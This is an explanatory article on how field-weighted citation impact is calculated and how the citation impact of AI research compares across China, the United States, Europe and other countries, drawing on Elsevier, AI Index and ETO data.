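# Field-weighted citation impact of AI research by country

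## How field-weighted citation impact is calculated

Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) measures how many citations a researcher's, university's or country's papers receive, relative to similar papers worldwide. Similar papers are those from the same field and year and of the same document type, such as an article, a review or a conference paper. The world average is 1.0, so a value of 1.48 means 48% more citations than the average for similar papers, and 0.85 means 15% fewer. The publisher Elsevier computes FWCI from Scopus, its database of publications and citations.

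Elsevier's figures for AI research reached a policy audience through a company digest and through the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. Elsevier prepared the two-page digest, *Artificial intelligence* (2020), for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019, and a freedom-of-information request made it public the next year. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) charted field-weighted citation impact for China, the United States and Europe. The AI Index (2021) plotted it for individual countries.

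### Why raw citation counts mislead

Citation habits differ greatly between fields. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) counted citations through the end of 2008 to papers published in 1999. Papers in biochemistry and molecular biology averaged 28.9 citations, while papers in mathematics averaged 3.4. A paper with ten citations would therefore be well above average in mathematics but well below average in biochemistry. In a theoretical companion paper with the same main title, Waltman and colleagues attribute such gaps to the length of reference lists, the age of the works cited, and how often other fields cite the work. Databases also cover some fields more fully than others, and they don't count citations from papers they don't include.

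Age matters as much. The biochemistry papers averaged 0.5 citations at the end of their first calendar year and 14.5 four years later. A country whose output is growing quickly has younger papers, on average, than one with steady output, so its raw citations per paper would look low even if each paper did as well as others of its age. Document type also matters, because reviews tend to get more citations than ordinary articles. This is why an AI conference paper should be compared with other conference papers.

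### From one paper to a country

The calculation starts with a corpus, the set of papers that a study counts as AI research. From it the analyst takes every paper with an author in the country concerned. For each paper, Elsevier counts the citations received in the year of publication and the three following years. It then finds the average number of citations, over the same window, for all Scopus papers of the same field, year and type. That average is the expected number of citations. Elsevier divides the actual count by the expected one and averages the resulting ratios over all the country's papers:

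**FWCI = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / eᵢ)**

Here N is the number of papers, cᵢ is the number of citations paper i received within the window, eᵢ is its expected number of citations, and Σ is the sum over all N papers.

Elsevier's *Field Weighted Citation Impact Calculation example* uses three publications. The first, an immunology article from 2009, received 2, 3, 13 and 23 citations over four years, for a total of 41. Comparable articles averaged 18.09, so its ratio is 41 / 18.09 = 2.27. The second, a 2010 review with 108 citations, belongs to both immunology and parasitology, where the averages are 26.50 and 13.35. Elsevier combines these averages with a harmonic mean, 2 / (1/26.50 + 1/13.35) = 17.76, which gives a ratio of 6.08. The third is a 2013 erratum with no citations. Errata in its category had none either, and Elsevier sets its ratio to zero. The FWCI of the set is the mean of the three ratios,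 (2.27 + 6.08 + 0) / 3 = 2.78.

Using the harmonic mean for papers in more than one field keeps the world average at exactly 1. Waltman and colleagues show this with an imaginary world of five papers, one of which belongs half to a field averaging 3 citations and half to a field averaging 7. The mean ratio of actual to expected citations is 101/105, or about 0.96, if that paper's expected count is the ordinary average of 5, but 1 if it is the harmonic mean of 4.2.

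Scopus gives a paper the subject categories of its journal, so Elsevier compares an AI paper in a radiology journal with other radiology papers, not with other AI papers. Recent papers have not yet had the full citation window. Elsevier compares them with equally recent papers, which is fair on average, but early citation counts predict later ones poorly. Waltman and colleagues found that for mathematics papers from 1999, the correlation between citations at the end of the first calendar year and at the end of 2008 was only 0.25, compared with 0.55 in biochemistry.

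OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, uses the same ratio and four-year window as Scopus in its *Field-Weighted Citation Impact*. The expected values depend on which papers and citations a database holds, so one paper can have different FWCIs in OpenAlex and Scopus.

### Mean of ratios or ratio of totals

Suppose a country has three AI papers.

| Paper | Citations | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
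| A | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | |

The mean of the ratios is (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.83. Total citations divided by total expected citations is 15 / 16 = 0.94. The results differ because the mean of ratios weights all three papers equally, while the ratio of totals weights each paper's ratio in proportion to its expected citations. Papers A and B then have a weight of 1.125 each, and paper C has a weight of 0.75. Paper C is uncited, but it has fewer expected citations than the others, so it lowers the ratio of totals less than it lowers the mean of ratios.

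Citation researchers argued over this choice around 2010. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University had for more than a decade used a ratio of totals as its main measure, called the crown indicator. Jonas Lundberg, and later Tobias Opthof and Loet Leydesdorff, objected that each paper should be normalised before averaging. Moed (2010), in *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, defended the Leiden practice. He argued that a research group produces a coherent body of work and that the ratio of totals measures the impact of that body as a whole. He also asked whether the measure suits larger units such as universities. A country's AI papers are less of a single body of work than a university's papers, so his defence gives little support to using totals for national comparisons.

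Waltman and colleagues, who worked at the Leiden centre, agreed with the critics. In one of their examples, two research groups each have 100 papers in subfield X, where the average paper has 10 citations, and 100 in subfield Y, where it has 20. Group A scores 1.00 in X and 2.00 in Y, while group B scores 2.20 and 1.20. The mean of ratios puts B ahead, 1.70 to 1.50. The ratio of totals puts A ahead, 1.67 to 1.53, because Y, where A does better, has more citations and so counts for more in the totals. If every citation count in Y fell to a quarter of its value, for the two groups and the rest of the world, each group's score in each subfield would stay the same, but the ratio of totals would put B ahead, 1.87 to 1.33.

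Their other argument is that a measure should be consistent, meaning that two sets with the same number of papers should keep their order when an identical paper is added to each. Suppose the first set has one paper with 3 citations against 1 expected, the second has one with 12 against 6, and each gains an uncited paper with 2 expected citations. The ratio of totals falls from 3 to 1 in the first set and from 2 to 1.5 in the second, which reverses their order. The mean of ratios keeps the order, falling from 3 to 1.5 in the first set and from 2 to 1 in the second. They also proved that only the mean of ratios both has this property and, within a single field, reduces to average citations divided by the field's average.

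A ratio of totals is still appropriate in some cases. Income per head in the European Union, as the same paper points out, is total income divided by total population, and an unweighted average of the national figures would be a poor substitute. Weighting papers equally also has a drawback, because very recent papers have such low expected citation counts that a few citations can produce a huge ratio. In a Dutch chemistry group that Waltman and colleagues examined, a paper with five citations had a ratio of 11. *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time*, a 2011 paper from the critics' side, accepts normalising before averaging but objects that the new measure is still an arithmetic mean of very skewed data.

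For large countries, the choice of formula makes little difference. Across the 58 countries with the most papers in Web of Science, a rival of Scopus, Waltman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two formulas for 2001–2008. The United States scored 1.38 on the ratio of totals and 1.39 on the mean of ratios, and ranked second on both. That comparison covered all fields except the arts and humanities, and one country's AI papers are a much smaller set. The correlation was still 0.98 for universities with about 15,000 papers on average, but dropped to 0.85 for research groups with about 130 papers. The formula is unlikely to decide a comparison between China and the United States, but it could affect how a country with a few hundred AI papers compares with others.

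Published definitions of FWCI are loose and sometimes conflict. Shoham and colleagues describe it as the average citations of a region's AI authors divided by the average for all AI authors. The 2019 AI Index also describes one average divided by another, but adds that the comparison is within the same year, subject area and document type. Elsevier's help page for its research-management software Pure, *Field-Weighted Citation Impact (FWCI) Metrics*, defines FWCI as total citations divided by total expected citations, which conflicts with the company's own worked example. Elsevier supplied the AI Index's figures, so they are probably means of ratios, even though the Index describes them as a ratio of means.

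### Rebasing to the AI average

An FWCI of 1.0 is the average for the wider subject to which a paper's journal belongs. If AI papers attract more citations than other papers in that subject, the average AI paper scores above 1.0, and a country's AI papers can score above 1.0 but still below the AI average. Rebasing removes this effect by dividing a country's FWCI by the average FWCI of all AI papers. If that average is 1.2, the rebased score for the country in the example is 0.83 / 1.2 = 0.69. Its papers receive 17% fewer citations than expected for their subjects, and its FWCI is 31% below the AI average.

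Rebasing doesn't change the ranking of countries, because every country's FWCI is divided by the same number, but it can change a trend. If the AI average later rose from 1.2 to 1.6 while the country stayed at 0.83, its rebased FWCI would fall from 0.69 to 0.52. A report can also contain both rebased and ordinary values. Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* digest compares regions in a rebased chart. Its figures on the next page, for papers written jointly by universities and companies, are not labeled as rebased and are on a different scale.

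### Assigning a paper to countries

A paper's country depends on the organisations its authors list. According to Shoham and colleagues, Elsevier uses each author's primary organisation, and uses the location of its headquarters if the author gives no other location. It assigns an author who writes only "Google" to the United States, and one who writes "Google Zurich" to Europe.

Papers with authors in several countries can be credited by full or fractional counting. For example, suppose a paper has three authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, and has 12 citations against 6 expected. Full counting credits each country with the whole paper, so the ratio of 2.0 enters both national averages with a weight of 1. Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper between the countries. Dividing it by number of authors gives the United States 0.75 of a paper and China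 0.25, while dividing it equally between countries gives each 0.5. If China's only other paper has a ratio of 0.5 and a weight of 1, China's FWCI is 1.25 under full counting, but (0.25 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.8 under fractional counting by author.

Elsevier's figures in the AI Index use full counting, so a paper from Harvard and Oxford counts once for the United States and once for Europe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also gives each country full credit, reasoning that nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which runs a tracker of critical technologies, divides credit among a paper's authors.

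### Citation share and highly cited papers

Many comparisons of national AI research use other measures, such as citation share, which is the percentage of all citations to AI papers that go to one country's papers. Citation share rises with volume, so a country that doubles its output of average papers gains citation share even though its FWCI does not change. In the journal data for 2020 that the AI Index took from Microsoft Academic Graph, China had 20.7% of AI citations and 18.0% of AI papers, while the United States had 19.8% of citations and 12.3% of papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.15 for China and 1.61 for the United States. This ratio is rough because it doesn't adjust for field or the age of papers, but it shows that a country can have the largest citation share while receiving fewer citations per paper than another country.

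A highly cited paper is one above a citation threshold, often the top 10%, 5% or 1% for its field and year. CSET uses the 90th percentile. Analysts report such papers either as a percentage of a country's own output, which does not depend on how much the country publishes, or as the country's percentage of the world's highly cited papers, which does. According to Elsevier's support page *What is Field-weighted Citation Impact (FWCI)*, the percentiles shown in Scopus are based on raw citation counts across all fields. A paper in a heavily cited field can therefore be in a high percentile with an FWCI below 1.00.

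FWCI and the highly cited percentage can also rank two countries in opposite orders when both measures use the same fields and years. Suppose one country has 10 papers, each with a ratio of 1.5, and another has 100 papers, 20 with a ratio of 5 and 80 with a ratio of 0.25. The first country has the higher FWCI, 1.5 to 1.2. But if a paper needs a ratio of at least 3 to count as highly cited, none of the first country's papers qualify, compared with 20% of the second's. If all papers have the same expected citation count, the second country also receives eight times as many citations.

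## What Elsevier's 2018 report measured and found

Elsevier had ranked countries by the citation impact of their AI papers before its 2018 report. It supplied Scopus data for 2011 to 2015 to a magazine, which published them in Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* (2017). China published the most, with just over 41,000 papers. The United States had about 25,500, Japan 11,700 and the United Kingdom 10,100. By FWCI, China came 34th. These were the top ten:

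| Country or region | FWCI | Papers, 2011–2015 (nearest hundred) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2.71 | 1,700 |
| Singapore | 2.24 | 2,400 |
| Hong Kong | 2.00 | 2,200 |
| United States | 1.79 | 25,500 |
| Italy | 1.74 | 6,200 |
| Netherlands | 1.71 | 2,500 |
| Australia | 1.69 | 5,200 |
| Germany | 1.66 | 8,000 |
| Belgium | 1.64 | 1,500 |
| United Kingdom | 1.63 | 10,100 |

The United States published more than ten times as many papers as any of the three places ranked above it. Among institutions with more than 500 AI papers, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the highest field-weighted citation impact, at 3.57. Only one such institution in mainland China, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, scored above the world average, at 2.26.

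A few heavily cited papers can raise a country's average even if its typical paper is cited no more than another country's. China's rank therefore doesn't show that most Chinese papers were of lower quality than American ones, although Times Higher Education took it to suggest this. The ranking also lists Hong Kong separately. If mainland papers averaged 0.70, for example, including Hong Kong's would raise the figure to about 0.77, ignoring papers with authors from both places.

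### How Elsevier chose the papers

Elsevier's full *Artificial intelligence* report, published in November 2018, used a new corpus of about 600,000 Scopus papers from 1998 to 2017. Maria de Kleijn, who ran Elsevier's analytical services, explained in her February 2019 slides on the report that experts had no common definition of AI, and that work called AI twenty years earlier might now pass as ordinary computer science. Elsevier therefore built its definition from the vocabulary people use when they teach, research, patent and report on AI.

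Elsevier's text-analysis software extracted candidate terms from books, course syllabi, patents and news articles, and Elsevier's staff then cut the list to 797 keywords. Shoham and colleagues report that there were 20,000 candidates. Dunham, Melot and Murdick report 800,000 in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), probably for an earlier stage of the same process.

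Searching by keywords alone returned too many papers that weren't about AI, because "neural networks" also turns up in biology and "ethical values" could appear in almost any field. Elsevier asked outside experts to comment on its keyword list, but they couldn't agree on a set of terms that was both broad enough and specific enough to AI. Elsevier's own experts then scored each keyword on a three-point scale, and the outside experts labelled papers instead. To remove the false positives, Elsevier trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked publications. The classifier used the number and proportion of higher- and lower-scoring keywords in each title and abstract.

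Dunham and colleagues at CSET rebuilt this method and tested it on arXiv, a preprint server where authors choose subject labels for their own papers. Of the papers their version selected, 74% had an AI label (its precision), but it found only 49% of all papers with such a label (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.59. The paper's overview gives 0.66, which doesn't match the precision and recall in its results. A classifier that CSET built on a language model reached an F1 score of 0.84 on the same test. CSET trained its copy of Elsevier's method on arXiv papers, not on Elsevier's 1,500, so the original may have done better or worse. Missing half the field could bias a country's FWCI if the missing papers were cited at a different rate from the rest, as would happen if the keywords suited older topics and the country's most cited work was in newer ones.

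Other groups defined AI research differently. Elsevier counted a little over 60,000 AI papers for 2017, while the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) counted more than 143,000 for 2018 in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. The 2018 report's corpus was probably broader than the one behind the 2017 ranking. That ranking lists about 8,200 Chinese papers a year for 2011 to 2015, whereas figures from Shoham and colleagues imply roughly 15,000 for 2017. Some of the difference is real growth, but the two sets of FWCIs should not be read as one series.

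### Who published the most

World output of AI papers grew by more than 12% a year from 2013 to 2017, according to Research Information's *China leads way as AI accelerates*, compared with less than 5% a year in the five years before. Research output in all subjects grew by only 0.8% a year from 2013 to 2017. De Kleijn's slides divide the AI papers as follows:

| Period | China | Europe | United States | Other |
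|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 9% | 35% | 25% | 31% |
| 2003–2007 | 18% | 33% | 20% | 28% |
| 2008–2012 | 26% | 31% | 15% | 28% |
| 2013–2017 | 24% | 30% | 17% | 29% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, even though Elsevier used full counting. It presumably divided each region's count by the sum of the regional counts rather than by the number of separate papers.

"Europe" here means the 44 countries whose researchers were fully eligible for the European Union's Horizon research programme, at a time when the Union had 28 members. This definition explains why accounts of the same report name different leaders. Elsevier called Europe the largest producer, while Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* compared single countries and put China first. Counting only the European Union can also change the order of the regions. Castro and McLaughlin's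 *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2021) counted 24,929 Scopus papers from China for 2018 and 20,418 from the European Union, including the United Kingdom. In the AI Index's figures for that year, China and the 44-country Europe were almost level, at 28% and just over 27% of the world total.

China's share peaked in 2008–2012. Elsevier attributed part of this peak to a glut of conferences. Shoham and colleagues suggested that government research programmes had encouraged publication, and both explanations may be right.

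### Citation impact by region

China's FWCI rose from 0.72 in 2013 to 0.96 in 2017, according to Caixin Global's report on the study, so its papers went from 28% fewer citations than expected to 4% fewer. The American FWCI peaked at 1.96 in 2014 and fell to 1.49 in 2017, which roughly halved the country's lead over the world average. Papers from 2017 had less than two years to collect citations before Elsevier published the report, so that year's values were the most likely to change.

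TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that China's field-weighted citation impact rose from half the world average in 1998 to the average in 2017. Europe's rose from about 1 to about 1.25. TechNode said the United States had held or even raised its level since 1998, ending at about 1.5. That description omits the US peak in 2014 but is consistent with it.

Elsevier used rebased values in its digest, *Artificial intelligence*, and described the United States and Europe as largely stable. It wrote that China's rise came at the expense of the rest of the world. Rebasing fixes the AI average at 1 in every year, so if one large region rises and two others hold steady, the remaining countries must usually fall.

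A rising average also doesn't show what changed in China. FWCI would go up if researchers there wrote more papers that attracted very many citations, or fewer that attracted none.

### Regional reach, collaboration and mobility

Elsevier suggested that China's low score could be "a symptom of regional, rather than global, reach", meaning that researchers elsewhere might not come across Chinese papers or might not build on them. It also found that people used Chinese papers about as much as papers from other regions. This makes a lack of readers a less likely explanation, although many of those readers may have been in China.

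De Kleijn calls China "relatively isolated" in her slides and compares how often social media, blogs and news outlets mentioned each region's papers. In her notes, she adds an example from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Only 3% of respondents to its user survey were from China, and only ten of its top 100 users were Chinese nationals, four of whom lived abroad. But China had many competition sites of its own, one with 75,208 registered users, so the Kaggle numbers may reflect a preference for local sites. None of this measures who cites Chinese papers. A direct test of the explanation would count citations made inside China separately from those made elsewhere.

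Caixin Global reported two other explanations. De Kleijn pointed to the language barrier and to low rates of international cooperation and mobility. Sun Zhenan, a researcher at the Institute of Automation, said that Europe and the United States dominated the authoritative AI conferences and organisations. Chuan Tang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Elsevier interviewed for the report, put more emphasis on the research itself, saying that China lacked long-term basic research and that its scholars tended to follow Western trends. If Tang is right, better access to foreign readers would close only part of the gap.

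The share of papers with authors in more than one country doubled in all three regions over the twenty years, and higher shares were associated with higher FWCI. This does not establish that collaboration raises citations, because researchers whose work is already well known find foreign partners more easily. Under full counting, more joint work between Chinese and American authors also tends to bring the two countries' average FWCI closer together, even if each country's purely domestic papers do not change.

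Elsevier studied mobility among authors with at least 30% of their papers in AI, taking the region of an author's first paper as home. "Sedentary" authors had never published from another region. They made up 76% of AI authors in China, 52% in Europe and 38% in the United States, according to Shoham and colleagues. Someone who grew up in China but first published during a doctorate in California would count as American, so these shares miss moves made before an author's first paper.

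In all three regions, sedentary authors published the least, and authors who had moved for two years or more had the highest citation impact. In the United States, however, Elsevier found that sedentary researchers also had very high impact, which it took as a sign that American universities were competitive and able to keep their best people. TechNode wrote that researchers who stayed in the United States had the highest impact of all, which is hard to reconcile with the account by Shoham and colleagues.

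Between 1998 and 2017, China gained 0.1% more researchers than it lost, and the United States gained 0.3% more. De Kleijn described a "slow but steady" loss of top researchers from Europe, and Research Information noted that many European academics left for companies outside Europe.

### Papers written with companies

Papers with both university and company authors attracted far more citations than the average AI paper. The figures cover 1998 to 2017:

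| Region | Share of the region's AI papers | FWCI of these papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.9% | 3.41 |
| Europe | 3.6% | 2.46 |
| China | 2.3% | 2.64 |
| World | 3.4% | 2.53 |

TechNode presents the first column as each region's share of all such papers worldwide, but in Elsevier's digest it is the percentage of each region's own output that such papers make up. China's joint papers had a slightly higher FWCI than Europe's, so its low overall FWCI came from the other 97.7% of its papers.

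These joint papers account for only part of the American lead. If all American AI papers averaged 1.5 over the period and all Chinese ones 0.8, excluding the joint papers would lower the American average to (1.5 − 0.089 × 3.41) / 0.911 = 1.31 and, by the same calculation, the Chinese average to 0.76. The gap would shrink by about a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.55. Companies could also affect citations in other ways, such as through papers they publish alone or people they exchange with universities. De Kleijn told Caixin Global that staff moved between universities and industry eight times as often in the United States as in China.

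### The figures in the AI Index and official statistics

In the 2018 AI Index, Shoham and colleagues charted Elsevier's citation data from 1998 to 2016. They reported that American authors received 83% more citations than the world average, that Europe had stayed at about the average, and that Chinese authors received 44% more citations in 2016 than in 2000.

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which compiles indicators for the National Science Board, then charted the series for 2001 to 2017 in *Production and Trade of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*. It concluded that American AI research had "relatively more impact" and that China's impact was rising. NCSES also cited a 2019 study in which more than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors. That finding differs greatly from Elsevier's chart of international collaboration, whose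 axis ends at 45%.

A year later, the American lead looked much smaller. The 2019 AI Index put US FWCI for AI 40% above the world average, with Europe's again flat and China's rising. Its highlights described American FWCI as still about 50% higher than China's, which implies a Chinese value of about 0.93. Castro and McLaughlin used rebased FWCI to measure research quality in a ranking of AI powers, and gave 1.4 for the United States, 1.1 for the European Union and 0.8 for China. They dated these values to 2019, although the latest change they describe was in 2018.

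| Source | Year | Described as rebased | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global | 2014 | No | 1.96 | – | – |
| Caixin Global | 2017 | No | 1.49 | – | 0.96 |
| TechNode | 2017 | No | about 1.5 | about 1.25 | about 1 |
| Shoham and colleagues | Probably 2016 | Yes | 1.83 | about 1 | – |
| AI Index (2019) | Probably 2018 | Yes | 1.40 | about 1 | about 0.93 |
| Castro and McLaughlin | Given as 2019 | Yes | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

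The comparison between the United States and China is the most consistent across sources, since rebasing doesn't change the ratio of their values. In 2017 the US value was 1.55 times China's (1.49 / 0.96), close to the "about 50% higher" reported in the 2019 AI Index. Castro and McLaughlin's values give a ratio of 1.75, but they rounded to one decimal place, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.59.

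Rebasing could also explain most of the difference between the American values of 1.49 and 1.40. If the average AI paper had an FWCI of about 1.06, rebasing would change 1.49 to 1.40, China's 0.96 to 0.90, and Europe's 1.25 to 1.17. This is approximate because the two American values are probably from different years.

Shoham and colleagues described the 1.83 in the 2018 AI Index as rebased, but it may be ordinary FWCI. It would fit between 1.96 in 2014 and 1.49 in 2017 if all three came from one series without rebasing. It would not fit on the rebased chart in Elsevier's digest, whose axis ends at 1.60, if that chart plots single years. Europe's values suggest instead that the 2018 figures were rebased, because an ordinary FWCI of about 1.25 in 2017 is hard to reconcile with a flat line at the world average up to 2016. Elsevier may also have revised its data between editions. Research Information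 reported in 2018 that China had overtaken the United States in AI output in 2004, whereas the 2019 AI Index, also using Scopus, gave 2006.

The drop from 83% to 40% is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the American lead shrank, because it may combine a real decline with a change of baseline and a revision of the data. For the 2018 report at least, the data behind the graphs are public. Hellwig, Huggett and Siebert (2019), three of its authors, deposited them in the online repository Mendeley Data.

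## How the gap between China, the United States and Europe has changed

Few sources give the FWCI of AI papers by country after 2018, when the American value was about 50% higher than China's. Most later comparisons use highly cited papers, citation share or unweighted citations per paper, so trends are reliable only within a single measure and source.

### FWCI since 2018

The 2021 AI Index plotted the FWCI of each country with more than 1,000 AI papers against the number of papers its universities and companies wrote together. By 2026 the Index compared countries by citation share and by how many of the 100 most cited papers they produced.

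*A Comparative Analysis of the Performance of Leading Countries* (2024) extends the FWCI comparison to 2022. It uses SciVal, Elsevier's tool for analysing Scopus data, and covers the 15 countries with the most AI papers. Switzerland had the highest FWCI in the decade to 2022, as it had in Elsevier's ranking for 2011–2015. It also had the most citations per paper. Hong Kong and Singapore did best at publishing in the top 1%, 5% and 10% of journals, although a paper in a leading journal may attract few citations. China published the most papers, 281,650 from 1998 to 2022, but did not come first on any of the other measures.

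A country's FWCI for all research is not a substitute for its FWCI in AI. The UK government's *International comparison of the UK research base, 2025* (2025) puts the United Kingdom's FWCI for all research at 1.54 in 2022, the highest among its comparator countries, but the UK ranked tenth in AI for 2011–2015.

### Highly cited papers

In its 2019 analysis, AI2 ranked each year's AI papers by citations and counted how many of the top ones came from each country. In 2018, the United States had 29% of the most-cited 10% of papers, down from a high of 47% in 1982, and China had 26.5%. AI2 fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and predicted that China would pass the United States in the top half of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025.

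AI2 used a rough method to assign papers to countries. It counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, which left out government laboratories and many nonprofits. It counted an institution as Chinese if its address ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained a word such as "Beijing".

China has passed the United States in the top 10% of most-cited papers, but the date depends on the data. CSET later dated the change to 2016, whereas AI2's data still had the United States ahead in 2018. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, used OpenAlex articles up to 2022 and also found that China had overtaken the United States. AI2 was therefore right that China would pass the United States, but if CSET's data are the better guide, this had already happened three years before AI2 made its forecast.

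An earlier CSET brief, from 2021, used a stricter threshold, counting only papers in the top 5%. China had half as many of these papers as the United States in 2010 and about as many in 2019. CSET also changed how it identified AI papers, so the threshold alone does not explain the three years between 2019 and the year China overtook the United States in the top 10%.

Papers with both American and Chinese authors give a rough idea of how the gap changed next. In 2019 they made up 24% of each country's highly cited papers, which suggests the two totals were equal. In CSET's later data for the top 10%, they made up 28% of the American total in 2021 but only about 17% of the Chinese total. Since these are the same papers, China must have had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Much of China's relative gain came from papers without foreign co-authors, so collaboration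 with American researchers can't explain most of it. The United States still produced more of the highly cited papers in machine learning and in natural language processing from 2018 to 2022.

AI2's forecast for the top 1% is harder to check, because the later counts use either wider or much narrower thresholds. China and the United States were level in the top 5% by 2019, which makes it plausible that China overtook the United States in the top 1% by 2025. But the United States was still slightly ahead among the 100 most cited papers of 2024, roughly the top 0.04%.

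ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at CSET, publishes more recent counts. ETO's *Documentation* defines top-cited papers as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Dividing a country's top-cited papers by all its AI papers gives the percentage of its own output that reaches the top 10%. These are the results for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | AI papers | Share of world's papers | Share of world's top 10% | Own papers in top 10% | Citations per paper |
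|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 25% | 33% | 13.0% | 22.3 |
| United States | 261,681 | 14% | 24% | 16.4% | 33.9 |
| India | 186,797 | 10% | 6% | 6.1% | 11.4 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 4% | 8% | 18.2% | 34.2 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 4% | 5% | 12.8% | 27.1 |
| South Korea | 47,772 | 3% | 4% | 14.5% | 24.6 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 2% | 4% | 16.1% | 30.0 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 2% | 3% | 13.1% | 22.5 |

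China had the most top-cited papers, and its papers reached the top 10% by citations more often than the world average. American papers reached it about 1.3 times as often as Chinese ones, and British papers did so even more often. India published the third-most papers, but the percentage that reached the top 10% was well below average. ETO includes only papers with an English title or abstract, so it advises against drawing firm conclusions about China. Adding papers written only in Chinese would probably lower China's percentage, since few researchers abroad would read or cite them.

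According to Elsevier data reported in Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026), 26.7% of British AI papers from 2015 to 2024 were in the world's top 10%, about 1.5 times the 18.2% share for AI papers worldwide. The worldwide share is above 10%, so Elsevier must have set the threshold across a wider body of research than AI.

The 26.7% figure is the percentage of British AI papers that are highly cited. Sarah Main, a vice-president at Elsevier, mistakenly described it as the UK having "over a quarter" of the world's most highly cited AI research. The UK's share of all AI papers fell from 5.9% in 2015 to 4.6% in 2024. With papers highly cited at 1.5 times the average rate, the UK would have around 7% or 8% of the world's highly cited AI papers, in line with ETO's figure.

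Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, reached a more favourable result for China. Hung used OpenAlex data from the OECD, with fractional counting. A paper counts as high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. For 2025, the shares were as follows:

| Country or region | Share of all papers | Share of high-impact papers |
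|---|---|---|
| China | about 38% | about 48% |
| United States | 15–16% | 13–14% |
| European Union | 15–16% | 13–14% |
| India | about 13% | about 8% |

These are shares of the total for 11 countries and the European Union, not the world total. France, Germany and Spain count twice because they are also part of the Union. China's high-impact share is about 1.3 times its share of papers, the same ratio as in ETO's data. The two sources disagree about the United States, which is slightly below average here but well above average in ETO's figures. Hung's result is based on papers that had at most about a year to collect citations, so it may well change.

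### Citations per paper

In ETO's data, the average American paper had 1.52 times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. That is close to the ratio of 1.55 between the two countries' FWCIs in 2017, but ETO's averages don't adjust for the age of papers. This lowers China's average more than America's, because a larger share of China's papers are recent and have had less time to be cited. China's annual output grew by 119% between 2019 and 2024, while America's grew by 35%.

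Hung reports the opposite ranking, with China's average passing the American one around 2019 and reaching about 38 citations per paper in 2025, compared with about 15 for the United States. But papers from 2025 could hardly have averaged 38 citations by early 2026, when Hung downloaded the data. The series may assign citations to the year of the citing paper, in which case it doesn't show how often each year's papers were cited. ETO's averages are more reliable, even though they are biased against newer papers.

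### Citation share

In 2020, China narrowly led the United States in journal citations for the first time, according to the AI Index's 2021 edition. The United States led by a wide margin in conference citations, with 40.1% compared with 11.8% for China and 10.9% for the European Union, although the conference data for 2020 were incomplete. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%.

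The Index now uses OpenAlex and no longer separates the two kinds of paper in its country comparison, so its recent figures do not continue the earlier series. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university institute that publishes the Index, gives these shares for 2024:

| Region | Share of papers | Share of citations | Citation share ÷ paper share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.2 |
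| Europe | 11.1% | 19.5% | 1.8 |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.6% | 1.7 |

China narrowly had the largest share of citations. Relative to their output, Europe and the United States received about 1.5 times as many citations as China. This ratio is not FWCI, and if the citations include those to older papers, it favours regions that used to publish a larger share of all papers.

A bigger problem is that 39.3% of the 2024 papers had no known country. They still count towards the world total, which lowers every country's share of papers. If they received few citations, the average ratio for papers with a known country would be well above 1, perhaps as high as 1.6, and China's 1.2 would be below average.

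Between 2023 and 2024, America's share of papers fell by 3 percentage points, while its share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%. The ratio of its citation share to its paper share therefore rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. A change in the database's coverage, rather than a rise in the influence of American papers, would explain most of this increase. Stanford HAI gives such a change as the probable reason for the rise in papers without a country.

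*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database. Hook found that China had more than 40% of worldwide "citation attention" in 2024 and that its output matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined.

*China tops the world in artificial intelligence publications, database analysis reveals. Really!* (2025), a blog post quoting a news report on the analysis, lists 23,695 Chinese papers and 6,378 American ones out of slightly more than 57,000. China therefore had about 41% of the papers, and its share of citations was roughly in line with its output. Hook also found that the United Kingdom received more attention relative to its output than its size would suggest, and warned that the European Union risked losing visibility.

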